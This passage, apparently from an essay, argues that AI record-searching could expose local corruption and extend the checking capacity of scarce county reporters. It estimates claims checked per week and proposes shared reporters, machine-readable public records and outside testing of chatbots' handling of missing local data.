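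AI might still deter her by helping someone else expose her. Before AI, a company that had lost the road contract might have needed weeks to check whether the brother's other bids had also been suspiciously close to the winning price. Now it could search every contract in an afternoon and take the results to the county prosecutor. In the earlier example of the would-be liar, lying was no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed 19%. If prosecutors, auditors and rival bidders all search records this way, the chance of exposure could rise above such a threshold even in a county without a newspaper.

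AI checking works only if the records are available and someone acts on what it finds. In Bell, California, software could have flagged the city manager's salary years before the Los Angeles Times reported it, but someone would still have had to take the warning seriously and make it public.

### How AI could add checking capacity

AI helps most where a person is already checking claims. Suppose the county reporter can spend 30 hours a week on checking, and each claim takes four hours to find and read records and two to call people and write the story. She can check five claims a week. If AI reduces the work on records to half an hour, she can check 12. Even if the records took no time, she could check only 15, because she would still have to make the calls and write the story. If AI has also multiplied the number of false claims by ten, she will fall further behind.

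In a county without a reporter, the same software adds far less, because nobody is there to make the calls. Left to the market, AI could widen the gap between counties that have reporters and counties that don't. Counties could narrow it by sharing a reporter. If four news deserts paid for one together, she could check three claims a week in each, compared with none now. Software would transcribe their meetings, compare payments with contracts and flag anything unusual, and she would decide what to pursue and publish it under her own name.

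That arrangement needs counties to film their meetings and publish bids and payments in a form that software can read. It also needs funding that doesn't depend on website traffic. Residents who attended a meeting could correct a draft before the reporter checked it. Since February 2026, X has similarly let volunteers suggest changes to notes drafted by Grok, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

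Chatbot companies could help by having their chatbots tell residents when they find no local record, instead of substituting one from somewhere else. Outsiders would have to test whether the chatbots did this. Full Fact plans to publish more of its assessments over the next year, and its questions about differences between parts of the United Kingdom would be a good model for questions about individual American counties.
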